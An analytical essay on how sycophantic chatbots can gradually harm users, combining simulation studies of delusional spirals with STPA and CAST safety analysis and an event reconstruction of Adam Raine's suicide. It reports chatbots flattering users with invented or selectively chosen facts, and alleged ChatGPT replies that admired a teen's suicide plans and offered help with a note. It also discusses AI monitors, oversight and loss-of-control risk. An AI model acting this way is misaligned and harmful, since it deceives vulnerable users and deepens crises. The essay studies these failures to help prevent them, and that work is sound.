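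3. The chatbot replies with one claim. If it is being impartial, it picks one of the facts at random and reports it accurately. If it is being sycophantic, it makes whichever claim will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just expressed, even if it has to invent the claim.
4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot was impartial.

Each reply is sycophantic with probability *π*, which an earlier study cited by Chandra and colleagues put at 50–70% for leading models. The chatbot only agrees with the user's latest opinion and has no plan to persuade her of anything.

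Each reply that favours the falsehood multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5, so the first one raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. With their settings, she gets there when replies for the falsehood outnumber replies against it by 12, and every reply changes the odds by the same factor.

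The simulations covered 10,000 conversations for each value of *π*. With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare and happened only through runs of bad luck. Spirals were significantly more common even at *π* = 0.1, and at *π* = 1 half of the conversations ended in one. A chatbot that always agrees gives the user no real information, and she becomes certain of whichever opinion she favoured early on.

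The settings also imply a tipping point. At *π* = 0.7, a user who is more than about 54% sure of the falsehood will on average hear more for it than against it and drift further towards it. Below that point, she tends to drift back towards the truth. One unlucky reply at the start is enough to push her past the tipping point, so the timing of a reply matters here, unlike in the worked example.

The most useful comparison is with a chatbot that makes random false claims regardless of the user's opinion. This breaks the loop, because what the user says no longer affects what she hears. Spirals still occurred with this chatbot but were significantly rarer at every value of *π* above zero. So within the model, the feedback adds to the harm that false information causes on its own.

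### Truthful replies and forewarned users

Stopping the chatbot from making things up made spirals less common, but they still increased with *π*. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which of the two to report.

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief by selecting among true facts, because the evidence is mixed. At least one of the two facts points towards the falsehood in 64% of rounds, so a user who voices the false belief will usually hear something true in its favour. If she voices the true belief, the chatbot will report a fact against it only when both facts point that way, which happens in 16% of rounds. With a chatbot that always flatters and never lies, she drifts further into the falsehood once she is more than about 71% sure of it. A chatbot that cites real sources for every claim could have the same effect.

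Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies, while also working out what is true. Spirals became much rarer. When the chatbot was extremely sycophantic, the user noticed quickly and stopped trusting it. But at values of *π* from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, because the sycophantic chatbot was reliable often enough to be worth listening to.

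When the two remedies were combined, a chatbot restricted to true facts surprisingly misled the forewarned user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention. The forewarned user was still misled less often overall than an unwarned one.

Allan Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him and carried on anyway. Chandra and colleagues mention a second such case, Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The model is one explanation of why someone might carry on despite this suspicion without being foolish, but in practice exhaustion or emotional attachment could explain it just as well.

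Batista and Griffiths (2026) developed a similar theory in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and tested it on 557 people. Participants had to work out a rule that fitted the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how confident they were, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another example.

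When GPT-5.1 behaved as it ordinarily does, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When it gave random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one the researchers told to confirm each guess.

So real people become more confident on selected evidence, as the theory predicts. But the task took about five minutes, nobody cared much about the answer, and three rounds are too few to show whether confidence keeps building. There was also no clear support for the prediction that people find the rule more often when examples are chosen to contradict their guesses than when examples are chosen to confirm them. The rates were 14.1% and 8.4%, but the gap could easily be chance.

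### What the models leave out

Chandra and colleagues describe their model's parameter values as "fixed arbitrarily" but plausible, and say that the general pattern does not depend strongly on the exact values. The model is enough to show that sycophancy could cause spirals without any irrationality on the user's part. Because nobody estimated the values from people who had been through a spiral, the model can't be used to work out how many real spirals happen this way.

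The 50% starting point matters because few people start out thinking there is an even chance they have discovered mathematics that can break online encryption. A user who gave the idea a 1% chance would voice it about once in 100 rounds, so a chatbot that only agreed with her could rarely encourage it. The model is better at explaining how a user moves from 50% to certainty than how a very strange idea gets started. Such ideas may start partly because real chatbots introduce ideas themselves, which the modelled chatbot never does.

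Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal Bayesian users as an upper bound on how well real people could resist. That holds only if other things are equal, but the simulated users have no source of information except the chatbot. Real people also have friends, doctors and search engines, and Brooks got out of the loop by asking a different chatbot, so in that respect an ordinary person may be safer than a simulated user.

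The simulated chatbot also responds only to the latest opinion, whereas Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages was the strongest influence. Adding this consistency to the model would probably make spirals harder to escape.

All these models also reduce a person to one or two numbers. A single belief is a reasonable summary of what happened to Brooks, but less so for Raine, whose parents describe loneliness, grief and repeated suicide attempts. The models leave out lost sleep, which could form its own reinforcing loop, as well as family members and outside events. Sewell Setzer died days after getting into trouble at school and losing his phone, and a smooth curve cannot represent events like these.

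How much a single reply matters also depends on the mathematics of the model. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a user's opinion as able to switch between two stable states, one of them delusional. Flattery and the echoing of the user's views are among the parameters that shape these states. In such a system, most replies would have no lasting effect, but one that arrived when the user was close to the boundary could push him into the delusional state. An investigator who assumed that delusion grows steadily would miss the importance of that reply.

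### What chat logs could settle

The worked example suggests that researchers would need to score how strongly a user holds a belief in each session, not just record a yes or no for each message. Sessions in which the belief came up but the chatbot did not validate it would help them estimate how quickly the belief fades. The other sessions would show how much validation strengthens the belief and how closely validation follows the belief's strength. Researchers could combine these estimates into a loop gain for each user and check it against later sessions not used in the estimate.

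The share of messages or chats that contain self-harm language is a better measure than a count, because a count also rises when a person writes more. The number of Raine's messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm rose roughly eightfold between December and April, but he was also writing far more. His lawyers say that the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from about 1.6% in January to about 17% in April. This share measures how often the subject came up, but not how strong the thoughts were.

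A feedback loop would be less plausible if the belief grew just as fast during breaks from the chatbot, or if validation made no difference after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Mehta and colleagues found evidence against the second possibility, but only within single conversations. In their model, a chatbot message loses half its direct influence on the user in less than one turn, so that influence cannot explain how a belief grows over several months. If most of the change in a log came in two or three sudden jumps, that would favour a tipping point over steady growth.

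The effect of memory would be fairly easy to test. Without memory, the chatbot's first reply in a new conversation should depend only on the user's first message and the developer's instructions. If that reply endorses a theory the user has not mentioned that day, something has carried over from an earlier conversation. Researchers would need to know which users had memory switched on and what the chatbot had stored about them.

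Model updates offer the best chance to observe a change in *c*. When a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic, *c* falls on the same day for every user, whatever else is happening in their lives. If loops were driving the harm, growing beliefs should level off or begin to fade in the following weeks, most clearly among people who kept talking to the chatbot as much as before. If beliefs kept growing at the same rate, the chatbot was probably not driving them.

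## Where are the unsafe control actions when no single reply does the damage?

In the worked example of a belief that grew by 5% a session, no one session caused the loss, and the useful question was why the chatbot validated the belief so readily. STPA suits such questions because it is used to find unsafe control actions, which can be unsafe without causing a loss by themselves. But every unsafe control action belongs to a controller, so an investigator first has to decide who is controlling whom. This is hard in a closed loop, where the user and the chatbot each change what the other does next.

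### Who controls whom?

In STPA, a controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal and usually supervises what it controls. Air traffic controllers control pilots in this sense, even though pilots may refuse an instruction for safety reasons. Leveson and Thomas don't count influence as control. A pilot who declares an emergency can make the whole control room change its plans, but the declaration is feedback because the pilot has no authority over the control room.

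Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, applied the same ideas to systems made of people. She says a controller needs a goal, a way to change the state of the process, and a mental model of the process.

A chatbot that flatters someone into a delusion fails this test because, although it changes the person's state, neither the chatbot nor its developer is trying to cause the delusion. The same chatbot passes when it gives a suicidal user a hotline number, because the developer has given it the job of directing people to help. A goal that comes from a designer is enough. Leveson and Thomas treat the software that applies an aircraft's brakes after landing as a controller, although the software has no desires of its own.

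An investigator who examined only the chatbot's purposeful actions would therefore miss most of the flattery, which is the cause of harm in the loop models. It is better to start from the chatbot's responsibilities. If the developer made the chatbot responsible for keeping users out of a hazardous state, it fails to do so when it affirms a delusion, whatever caused the affirmation.

Nobody seems to have published an STPA or CAST analysis of a chatbot crisis, so the three control structures that follow are illustrations.

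In the simplest control structure, the user controls the chatbot as a tool. Prompts are the control actions and replies are the feedback. Allan Brooks took ChatGPT's repeated reassurances as a check on his work, but the answers mostly reflected what he had told it, so his process model of ChatGPT was wrong. The operator in Leveson's example of a tank spill made a similar mistake about his control panel.

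This structure helps explain why a sensible person believes a chatbot. It does little to explain the user's own decline, because the user is the controller and the analysis focuses on what is being controlled. It also leaves the user responsible for everything. OpenAI assumes something like this structure when it argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

Alternatively, an analyst can treat the chatbot as the controller and the user's state as the controlled process. The control actions are then referrals, corrections, refusals and encouragement to see other people, and the feedback is whatever the user types. This structure shows late and missing actions, as well as the poor quality of the feedback. For example, ChatGPT had only Raine's account of what his mother had noticed. But the structure doesn't explain why the chatbot behaves as it does.

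In the last structure, the developer controls the whole conversation, and the user and the chatbot together are the controlled process. The developer acts through training, standing instructions, the design of memory, monitoring and cut-offs. Its feedback consists of test results, complaints and counts of flagged messages. Identifiable people made the developer's decisions at particular times, so an investigator can ask the questions that Leveson asked about the refrigeration at Bhopal. The weakness of this structure is that it can miss harm to individuals, because an average over hundreds of millions of users can improve while one of them gets worse.

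The first two structures describe the same loop from opposite ends, and the developer's structure contains both. Which of the two fits better can change over the months. Mathias Habib began by using ChatGPT as a tool, but his parents allege that it later led him.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It mentions "control inversion", another researcher's term for an AI coming to control the people who should control it. The term is too strong for a chatbot with no aim of its own, but checking who raised each new topic would show roughly when the user stopped setting the direction.

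### Does it matter if the structure is wrong?

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. If an analyst files a control action as feedback, the search for unsafe control actions will miss it, but the later search for causes covers faulty feedback and should find the same problem.

This works well for ChatGPT's reassurance to Brooks. If the reassurance was a control action, it was unsafe because nobody else was checking his idea. If it was feedback to Brooks as the user of a tool, it was false and left him with a wrong process model. Either way, the analyst ends up asking why ChatGPT gave it.

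Treating ChatGPT as a tool works less well for an omission. Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT alerted nobody after he asked about ending his life. An analyst who models ChatGPT as a controller has to consider this, because withholding a control action is one of the four types of unsafe control action. Modelling it as a tool leaves little to examine, because STPA recognises missing feedback only when the controller needs that feedback to do its job, and Habib did not need ChatGPT to tell him what he had just typed.

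Duration is also easy to lose, because a companion role that goes on for months can't be described as information that arrived late or wrong. Omission and duration are both prominent in gradual harm, so the reassurance is weakest where investigators of these cases would most want to rely on it. Drawing the structure both ways takes an extra afternoon.

### A table of unsafe control actions

An entry in an STPA table names the controller, the type of unsafe control action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. Beginners tend to write the result where the context should go, as in "The chatbot affirms a belief, causing psychosis." An engineer needs to know when affirming a belief is unsafe, so a more useful entry would be "The chatbot affirms a false belief after weeks in which the user has grown more isolated." The context also has to describe the real situation, which may differ from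 what the controller believed.

The entries below, again an illustration, use three hazards:

- **H1:** a user's false belief is growing, and nobody the user trusts is challenging it.
- **H2:** a user is in danger of suicide or violence, and nobody able to help knows.
- **H3:** a user depends on the chatbot so heavily that sleep or other relationships are giving way.

| Controller | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
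|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Does not question a claim when the user has stopped mentioning anyone who disagrees (H1) | Affirms a false belief after weeks of growing isolation (H1) | Gives a crisis referral only after the user has reported an attempt (H2) | Keeps up a companion role while the user's friendships lapse (H3) |
| Automated monitor | Sends no alert when a user's risk scores rise for weeks but each stays under the limit (H2) | Clears a message as safe when the same user described a plan the day before (H2) | Sends the alert after the user has logged off in danger (H2) | Ends closer monitoring after a few calm days, when the user has only become more guarded (H2) |
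| Developer | Adds no check across conversations when memory already carries a user's theories across them (H1) | Releases a more agreeable model when some users are already in delusional spirals (H1) | Relaxes a rule on self-harm before testing what will replace it (H2) | Withdraws a safeguard after a quiet period, when the risk is unchanged (H1, H2) |
| Parent or clinician | Does not ask about chatbots when a teenager has become withdrawn (H2, H3) | Removes the chatbot abruptly when the user has no other support (H2) | Arranges care only after months of sleepless nights (H2, H3) | Ends follow-up when mood lifts but nightly use continues (H3) |

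STPA assumes the worst conditions when it classes a control action as unsafe. Many parents will do something in the bottom row without anything bad happening, and the label isn't meant to blame them.

Psychological harm has appeared in such a table before. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, analysed a self-driving car that makes an emergency stop when a pedestrian and a dog step out from between parked cars. The unsafe control actions they list include braking abruptly and telling the driver too late. They also added a box for the driver's psychological state to the control structure, which analysts don't usually do.

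The precedent applies only partly to the chatbot cases. Everything in its scenario takes seconds, and its table marks the duration type as not applicable for every control action. It also treats a loss of trust in the machine as the harm, whereas people in the chatbot cases trusted the machine too much.

Some researchers are already testing the timing of a chatbot's response to a crisis. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates timing and omission in long-term AI mental health support. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested several chatbots with a simulated suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked her about suicidal intent in their first reply, but the study still reports a "high-intensity harm rate" of 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. In another of its cases, emotionally attuned replies did the harm by deepening the user's dependence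 and making suicidal thoughts seem normal.

What happens after a referral also matters, as the dispute over Raine's crisis referrals showed. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes that its earlier control actions worked, particularly when it gets no feedback. A chatbot that gives out a hotline number has no direct feedback on whether anyone called. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) separates replies in which the chatbot promises to stay from those in which it tells users to go where other people are, or to put away anything they could use to harm themselves. An investigator could use this coding scheme to tell a referral with real follow-up from one that was only a formality.

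The companion role is hard to analyze for a different reason. Leveson and Thomas say an analyst can treat braking as one continuous action or as separate start and stop commands, and will find the same problems either way. On Character.AI, choosing a character is something like a start command. In ChatGPT, a companion role can develop reply by reply, with no command to start or stop it. The entry on duration makes most sense as a question for the developer, who could create a stop command.

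The rows also interact. Stringfellow discusses the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which two crew members were both responsible for making sure the bow door was closed, and neither was available to do it. She thinks sharing a duty often gives a false sense of security. Parents may assume a company would not let a chatbot discuss suicide with a child, while the company assumes parents are supervising.

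### Can a harmless reply be an unsafe control action?

A reply can be an unsafe control action because of what came before it. Leveson and Thomas allow the context that makes an action unsafe to include the state of the process and any previous actions. They require a context because engineers would never include an action that was unsafe in all circumstances.

Salmani and Lewis mention an eating-disorder support chatbot that its operators suspended after users reported repeated recommendations about weight loss and calorie restriction. Advice to eat less is ordinary for many people, so someone reading one of those replies without knowing who received it might see nothing wrong.

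A sequence of software actions can also do harm when no single action does. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI agent that manages a calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, revealing the treatment. Reading a calendar, moving a meeting and sending an email are each harmless alone, so the paper's safety rules cover the path that information takes and the order of the steps.

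STPA also avoids the difficulty of assigning blame in the worked example, where removing any one session barely changed the outcome. Under STPA, an action can count as unsafe even if it doesn't determine whether a loss occurs. All 60 validations are therefore unsafe, and they share one line in the table because they are the same action in the same kind of context.

However, a controller can act on history only if that history is in its process model. Suppose a user spends weeks telling a chatbot that he no longer sees his friends, then opens a new conversation with memory switched off and asks what it thinks of his theory. An encouraging answer would be unsafe given his situation, but the chatbot doesn't know his situation. Calling the reply its unsafe control action seems to overlook the main problem, which is that the chatbot lacks the history.

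I think both sides are right, and that the objection changes where the fault lies without making the reply any safer. Leveson and Thomas want the context to state the true conditions precisely so that the analyst then has to explain why the controller didn't know them. The explanation could be any of these:

- **The chatbot had the information and did not act on it.** The small open models that Aquilina and colleagues tested are an example, since they recognised a deluded user's distress but were less likely to intervene. The feedback was there. What failed was the control algorithm, the controller's way of choosing an action, which for a chatbot depends on training.
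- **The company had the information and the chatbot did not.** The user's earlier conversations may sit on the developer's servers, along with the monitor's scores. Someone decided not to connect them, or never considered it.
- **Nobody at the company had it.** The user may never have typed it, in which case only a parent, a friend or a doctor could have known.

Under the middle explanation, there are two unsafe control actions instead of one. The first is the reply, and the second is the developer's decision to leave out the feedback, which affected every user. That decision is a single act with a date, even when the harm it allowed is gradual.

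A chatbot may not need the whole conversation history. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports an experiment in which the chatbot received a score for how delusional the user's latest message sounded. Delusion-related language had been rising over the conversations, but it rose more slowly or fell in several model families when the chatbot had the score. History seems to matter mainly as evidence of the user's present state, so a good measure of that state can replace many old messages. However, the score measured language rather than illness, and a single message can sound calm when the writer hasn't slept for three days. An investigator or monitor would need the longer record to notice that.

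Investigators who start from a loss and work upwards can always find some check that nobody made, enter it in the STPA table as an action not given, and so identify a culprit. They should include that entry in an accident report only if the controller could realistically have known of the danger and had something useful to do about it.

### Weakening safeguards and changing people

Research on loss of control of AI already distinguishes quick takeovers from gradual loss of control. Barrett and colleagues call the gradual kind "accumulative": threats and weaknesses build up until a trigger point. They share Leveson's view that controls weaken over time, and they recommend regular audits and a formal review of how every change affects safety.

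This fits well with the Raines' allegation that OpenAI twice loosened its rules on self-harm. If the allegation is true, these were changes to controls, and a review of the kind Barrett and colleagues recommend should have examined them.

It doesn't fit the user so well. In the worked example, the chatbot's readiness to validate stayed at 0.5 throughout. No safeguard decayed, because the arrangement was inadequate from the first session, though this took 56 sessions to become apparent. An audit that looked only for deterioration would have passed the arrangement every time. Barrett and colleagues also worked through only one simple structure, with a human controller and an AI inside the controlled process. They left automated AI controllers for later work, and a chatbot responsible for looking after a suicidal user is one.

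One of their observations is useful for gradual harm, though. They report that the developers of STPA now advise analysts to begin with the hazard and work back to its causes, partly because a cause and a hazard sometimes occur at the same time. This is good advice for an investigator with a huge chat log, who can ask what was keeping a user isolated and unchallenged in March without first finding the message that made him so.

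*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), raises the harder possibility that there might be no unsafe control action to find. They studied an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent, and paired STPA with FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which looks for accidents that arise when everyone is working normally. In one of their patterns, permission exceptions pile up, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more code with no more time. Each step is reasonable, but the steps all respond to the same pressures, so they reduce safety together.

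A chatbot could go wrong like this if every reply fell within the acceptable range but always at the agreeable end of it. Under STPA, somebody should have been checking the replies' combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues found that, in AI companies' published rules, code review judges individual changes and no named controller is responsible for their combined effect. I'd count this omission as an unsafe control action. FRAM better explains why sensible people let it happen, but its users are meant to observe the work directly, which no outsider has been able to do at a chatbot company.

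### From which message is it unsafe?

"After weeks of growing isolation" is a vague context, and an engineer would want a number. Leveson and Thomas leave the same gap in their braking example, where the brakes are unsafe if they come on more than "TBD" seconds after touchdown. Aircraft engineers can work out that number from the speed and the length of the runway, but nobody can do the same for isolation.

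Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, offer a formal definition. They had in mind users who extract forbidden material from a chatbot in small pieces. A conversation shows what they call conversational risk accumulation if:

1. the conversation as a whole breaks the rules;
2. a risk score *g*, worked out from each exchange by itself, stays below a limit *τ* throughout;
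3. a score *G*, which also takes account of the earlier exchanges, reaches a limit *θ* at some point.

An investigator could then date the onset to the first exchange at which *G* reaches *θ*. Under this definition, whether "no single reply did the damage" is true depends partly on *τ*, because with a strict enough limit, some reply in almost any long log would exceed it.

To test their detector, Mishra and colleagues wrote 1,200 artificial eight-turn conversations, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topic. Because they had written the conversations, they could label the turn where the harm began. Three existing tools that analyze complete conversations separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly on this data, but did not identify that turn. Anyone reading the chat logs of a person who has died has much the same difficulty, since it is far easier to see that a conversation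 went badly than to say when it started to.

In the worked example, the first unsafe session depends on the limit, the belief level at which the developer regards validation as unsafe. The loss came in session 56, when the belief reached 15. With a limit of 2, the first unsafe session is the 15th; with a limit of 5, it is the 33rd; and with a limit of 10, it is the 48th. Cutting the validation to the cautious level at any of these points would have prevented the loss, so no single limit is the correct one. A low limit gives more warning but interrupts more people whose enthusiasm would have faded by itself.

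A limit on the chatbot's behaviour avoids having to decide when validation became unsafe. In the example, the belief grows whenever the chatbot's readiness to validate is above 1/3. If the developer requires it to stay below that, every validation was unsafe from the first session. A developer could measure this readiness in testing, without knowing which users were vulnerable. People's beliefs fade at different rates, so the limit would have to suit someone whose beliefs fade slowly, and everyone else would get a more sceptical chatbot than they need.

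Thresholds can also be too low. Sterna and colleagues thought Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened too early when it told its simulated user to step away on day 3. If every chatbot did that, people would learn to ignore the advice.

But the vagueness has limits. Although people can argue about whether a companionable reply to Raine in January was unsafe, such a reply was clearly unsafe after the first suicide attempt he allegedly reported to ChatGPT, in March. An investigator could work from that date without deciding whether the January replies were unsafe.

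How quickly a controller has to act depends on the stage of the harm. Carlucci and colleagues list the case of an oversight team that shuts down an AI agent too late because its procedures are slow or the warning sat in a queue. They also note that companies review agents' sessions after the sessions end. A day's delay in reviewing a chatbot conversation would hardly matter during months of drift, but it could be decisive on the last night. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be difficult because AI acts faster than people can, whereas in the chatbot cases much of the change was slow enough for people to miss.

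### The user is a person, not a reactor

This approach treats a person as something to keep within safe limits, and there are good reasons to object. People have reasons for what they do, and they can lie to a chatbot, ignore it or close the window. Adults are also entitled to hold strange beliefs and to prefer a chatbot's company, and most users never agreed to have a software company supervise them.

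The objection is weaker as a point about method. A control structure doesn't assume obedience. Air traffic controllers direct pilots, for example, but pilots keep final authority over their own aircraft. Stringfellow points out that every person in a control structure is also a controller with their own control loops. She wants analysts to focus on the context in which people act, since an organisation can change that but not the person.

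Her requirements for a controller apply well to the user. Brooks had a goal and the means to pursue it, but his model of the chatbot was wrong. Somebody who hasn't slept for a week may have an accurate model but little ability to act on it. Checking these requirements gives an investigator better questions than "why didn't he stop?" and takes the user's choices more seriously than treating him as a vessel under pressure. Sirgabsou and colleagues treat the driver similarly in their analysis of the car. He remains a controller who can ask for the wheel, and they track his state of mind separately. Their hazards include the car misjudging his state and the car ignoring his requests.

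The moral side of the objection is stronger. Stringfellow's examples come from aircraft, factories and armed forces, where people accept a chain of command as part of the job. A parent has comparable authority over a 15-year-old. A chatbot company has no such authority over an adult such as Stein-Erik Soelberg, but it does have authority over its own product. I think the best solution is to treat the conversation, not the person, as the controlled process, so that the developer controls what the chatbot says, what it stores and when it stops. Most of the entries in the table still apply after this change, but those that reach outside the conversation, such as alerting a relative, need a separate justification.

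Collecting feedback without limit would also be a mistake. A chatbot that tracked every user's isolation and sleep for months would have a much better process model, but many people would reasonably refuse to use it. Others would stop confiding in it, which would make the feedback worse.

Some of the three hazards are also easier to defend than others. H3, heavy dependence on the chatbot, includes a judgement about how people ought to live, and someone with no friends may have nobody else to talk to. A developer that treated all dependence as dangerous would cut some of those people off from company they had chosen. H2 is much easier to defend. Raine allegedly told ChatGPT that he wanted his family to stop him, so alerting them would have been what he asked for.

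## What can CAST's list of events record when the harm is gradual?

CAST's first step includes listing the proximate events, those shortly before the loss. After a plant explosion, the list might cover a few hours or days. A chatbot user's decline can take months, and the log may hold thousands of messages, few of which would stand out to a reader who didn't know the outcome. Analysts have had similar difficulties with slow harm from a painkiller, a hospital algorithm and a theft of card data, and their lists include many entries that aren't events in the ordinary sense.

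### Three earlier analyses of slow harm

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes Couturier's STAMP analysis of the painkiller Vioxx. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because long-term use at high doses seemed to raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. One FDA scientist linked Vioxx to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

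Leveson's account of the events covers ten years, and almost every entry is a decision, a study or a letter. By December 1999 Vioxx had more than 40% of new prescriptions in its class. In March 2000 Merck announced that a trial had found that Vioxx carried twice the cardiovascular risk of an older painkiller. Two months later it published results that included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. In 2001 the FDA told Merck to stop misleading doctors. Some entries record things that did not happen, such as an animal study that the FDA recommended but nobody carried out.

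This account mentions no individual patients. Each heart attack had a date, but nobody could tell from one patient's history whether Vioxx had caused it, because people who don't take Vioxx have heart attacks too. Researchers could detect the harm only by comparing groups of patients.

The list also doesn't explain why the drug stayed on sale so long, so Couturier used system dynamics to explain it. More prescriptions brought Merck more money for marketing, which brought more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should have balanced this loop, but doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone discovered the first severe side effects. His recommendations covered nearly everyone involved, including doctors, whereas the official reforms concentrated on the FDA.

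Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, stretched the idea of an event further. They work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and their case is a health system that used a machine-learning model to choose patients for extra care. The model gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Their analysis has six "proximal events":

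1. Health systems set up care programmes for patients with complex needs.
2. The programmes cost so much that they had room for only a limited number of people.
3. Developers trained a model to predict future costs from insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need.
4. Hospitals used the model to score patients.
5. Patients above the 97th percentile got a place automatically, and those above the 55th got a referral for evaluation.
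6. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score.

A budget limit is not an event, scoring patients is a routine practice, and none of the entries has a date. The harm, a sick person not getting a place, happened to an unknown number of people on unknown days.

The list was still useful. Its third entry leads directly to one of the recommendations, to predict something other than cost. Another recommendation, to publish anonymised results of the model's decisions, came from a later step, in which Walsh and Schulker noticed that doctors, administrators and engineers had no feedback on how the model performed in use. The list could not record this gap, because feedback that was never given is not an event. However, the analysis is weak evidence that CAST discovers new causes, because other people had already found the disparity.

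The third case is a theft of payment-card data from TJX, an American retailer. *Cyber Safety* (Van Eikema Hommes, Salim and colleagues, 2015) analyses it with CAST. The attack began in 2005 and lasted more than a year and a half. The list of events has three stages: hackers broke into a Miami store's network through its Wi-Fi, connected the company's servers to their own, and sold the stolen data. The sales lasted almost eighteen months but take up one stage, presumably because one month was much like another.

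The TJX analysts then used a step on change over time, the eighth in the nine-step version of CAST, to ask how the company had become so exposed. The risk was low at first because nobody knew about the flaws in the Wi-Fi technology. Later, managers took comfort because nobody had broken in yet. In November 2005 the chief information officer suggested postponing an upgrade to stronger encryption and asked his staff to agree that the risks were small, and only two objected. Although this message has a date and a sender, it appears under change over time and not in the event chain because it did not help the hackers get from one step to the next.

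The analysts' comparison table lists eight recommendations that CAST produced. Canada's privacy regulator had made two of them, and the US Federal Trade Commission had made one of them and one similar to another. The table favors CAST because it leaves out any recommendations that only the regulators had made.

### Two event lists for one death

An entry on a CAST list can therefore be a budget limit, a design choice or a stage lasting eighteen months. An investigator of a chatbot case has a lot of freedom in choosing what to list, and different choices lead to different recommendations.

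The two lists below are illustrations based on the public record of Adam Raine's death. Most entries are allegations from the complaint by his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC.

The *backward list* starts from the death and works back through the events most directly connected with it:

1. **11 April 2025.** Raine sends ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations, and it answers his questions about them. OpenAI's software scores the image at 0% for self-harm risk. He dies within hours.
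2. **The night of 10 April.** ChatGPT helps him take alcohol without waking his parents.
3. **Early on 10 April.** ChatGPT offers to help him write a note to them.
4. **6–7 April.** He describes his plans, and ChatGPT responds with admiration.
5. **4 April.** He reports a fourth attempt, with photographs. ChatGPT gives first-aid advice and backs down when he makes light of the injuries.
6. **22–27 March.** He reports three attempts and says that he wants his family to find out.

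The *phase list* records changes in what he used ChatGPT for, in his condition, and in the product:

| Date | Entry | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI replaces an instruction to refuse requests about self-harm with one to stay in the conversation | Product change |
| September 2024 | He starts using ChatGPT regularly, for homework | New use |
| Late autumn 2024 | He writes about loneliness and bereavement | New use |
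| December 2024 | He first says that the possibility of suicide is calming; OpenAI's software flags two or three messages a week | First disclosure |
| January 2025 | He takes out a paid account; a few dozen chats a day, 1.6% with self-harm language | Change in use |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI issues new rules for its models, and self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content | Product change |
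| March 2025 | About 200 chats a day, 11% with self-harm language; 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning | Rise in use |
| 10 March 2025 | He asks whether he is suicidal, and ChatGPT tells him he is describing suicidal ideation | Missed chance |
| 22 March–4 April 2025 | He reports four attempts and says that nobody else knows | Missed chances |
| April 2025 | About 300 chats a day, 17% with self-harm language; more than 20 flagged messages a week | Rise in use |
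| 10–11 April 2025 | The final conversations, and his death | Loss |

The chat totals and percentages come from *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary that the family's side prepared for journalists.

The wording of an entry can bias the evidence toward one side. The family's summary describes the February change as removing a safeguard. Time reports that the new rules left self-harm off the list of disallowed content but elsewhere kept an instruction that the assistant must not encourage or enable it. An entry reading "OpenAI drops its rule on self-harm" would therefore be misleading.

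The names of the phases need the same care. Adam Raine's father, Matthew, testified to the Senate that ChatGPT had gradually turned from a homework helper into a confidant and then a suicide coach (Fortune, 2025). His lawyers use the same three phases as headings in the complaint. These phases describe only how the chatbot changed, although Adam was changing too. The table instead records what Adam was using ChatGPT for, which both sides could accept.

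The starting date is also arbitrary, since OpenAI's account begins about five years before the family's. An investigator building an event chain has to choose one of these starting dates. CAST doesn't require the events on its list to cause one another, so the list can include events from both accounts, such as the ignored cries for help that MLex (2025) quotes from OpenAI's filing.

### What each list leads an investigator to ask

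The backward list leads an analyst to ask why the software scored the last photograph at 0% when months of earlier messages pointed the other way, and why the conversation continued as usual after a boy had reported an attempt. The analyst would probably recommend judging an image together with the conversation around it, treating a reported attempt as an emergency, and bringing in a person. These are good recommendations, and they would affect relatively few users, but the earliest entry leaves only 20 days to act.

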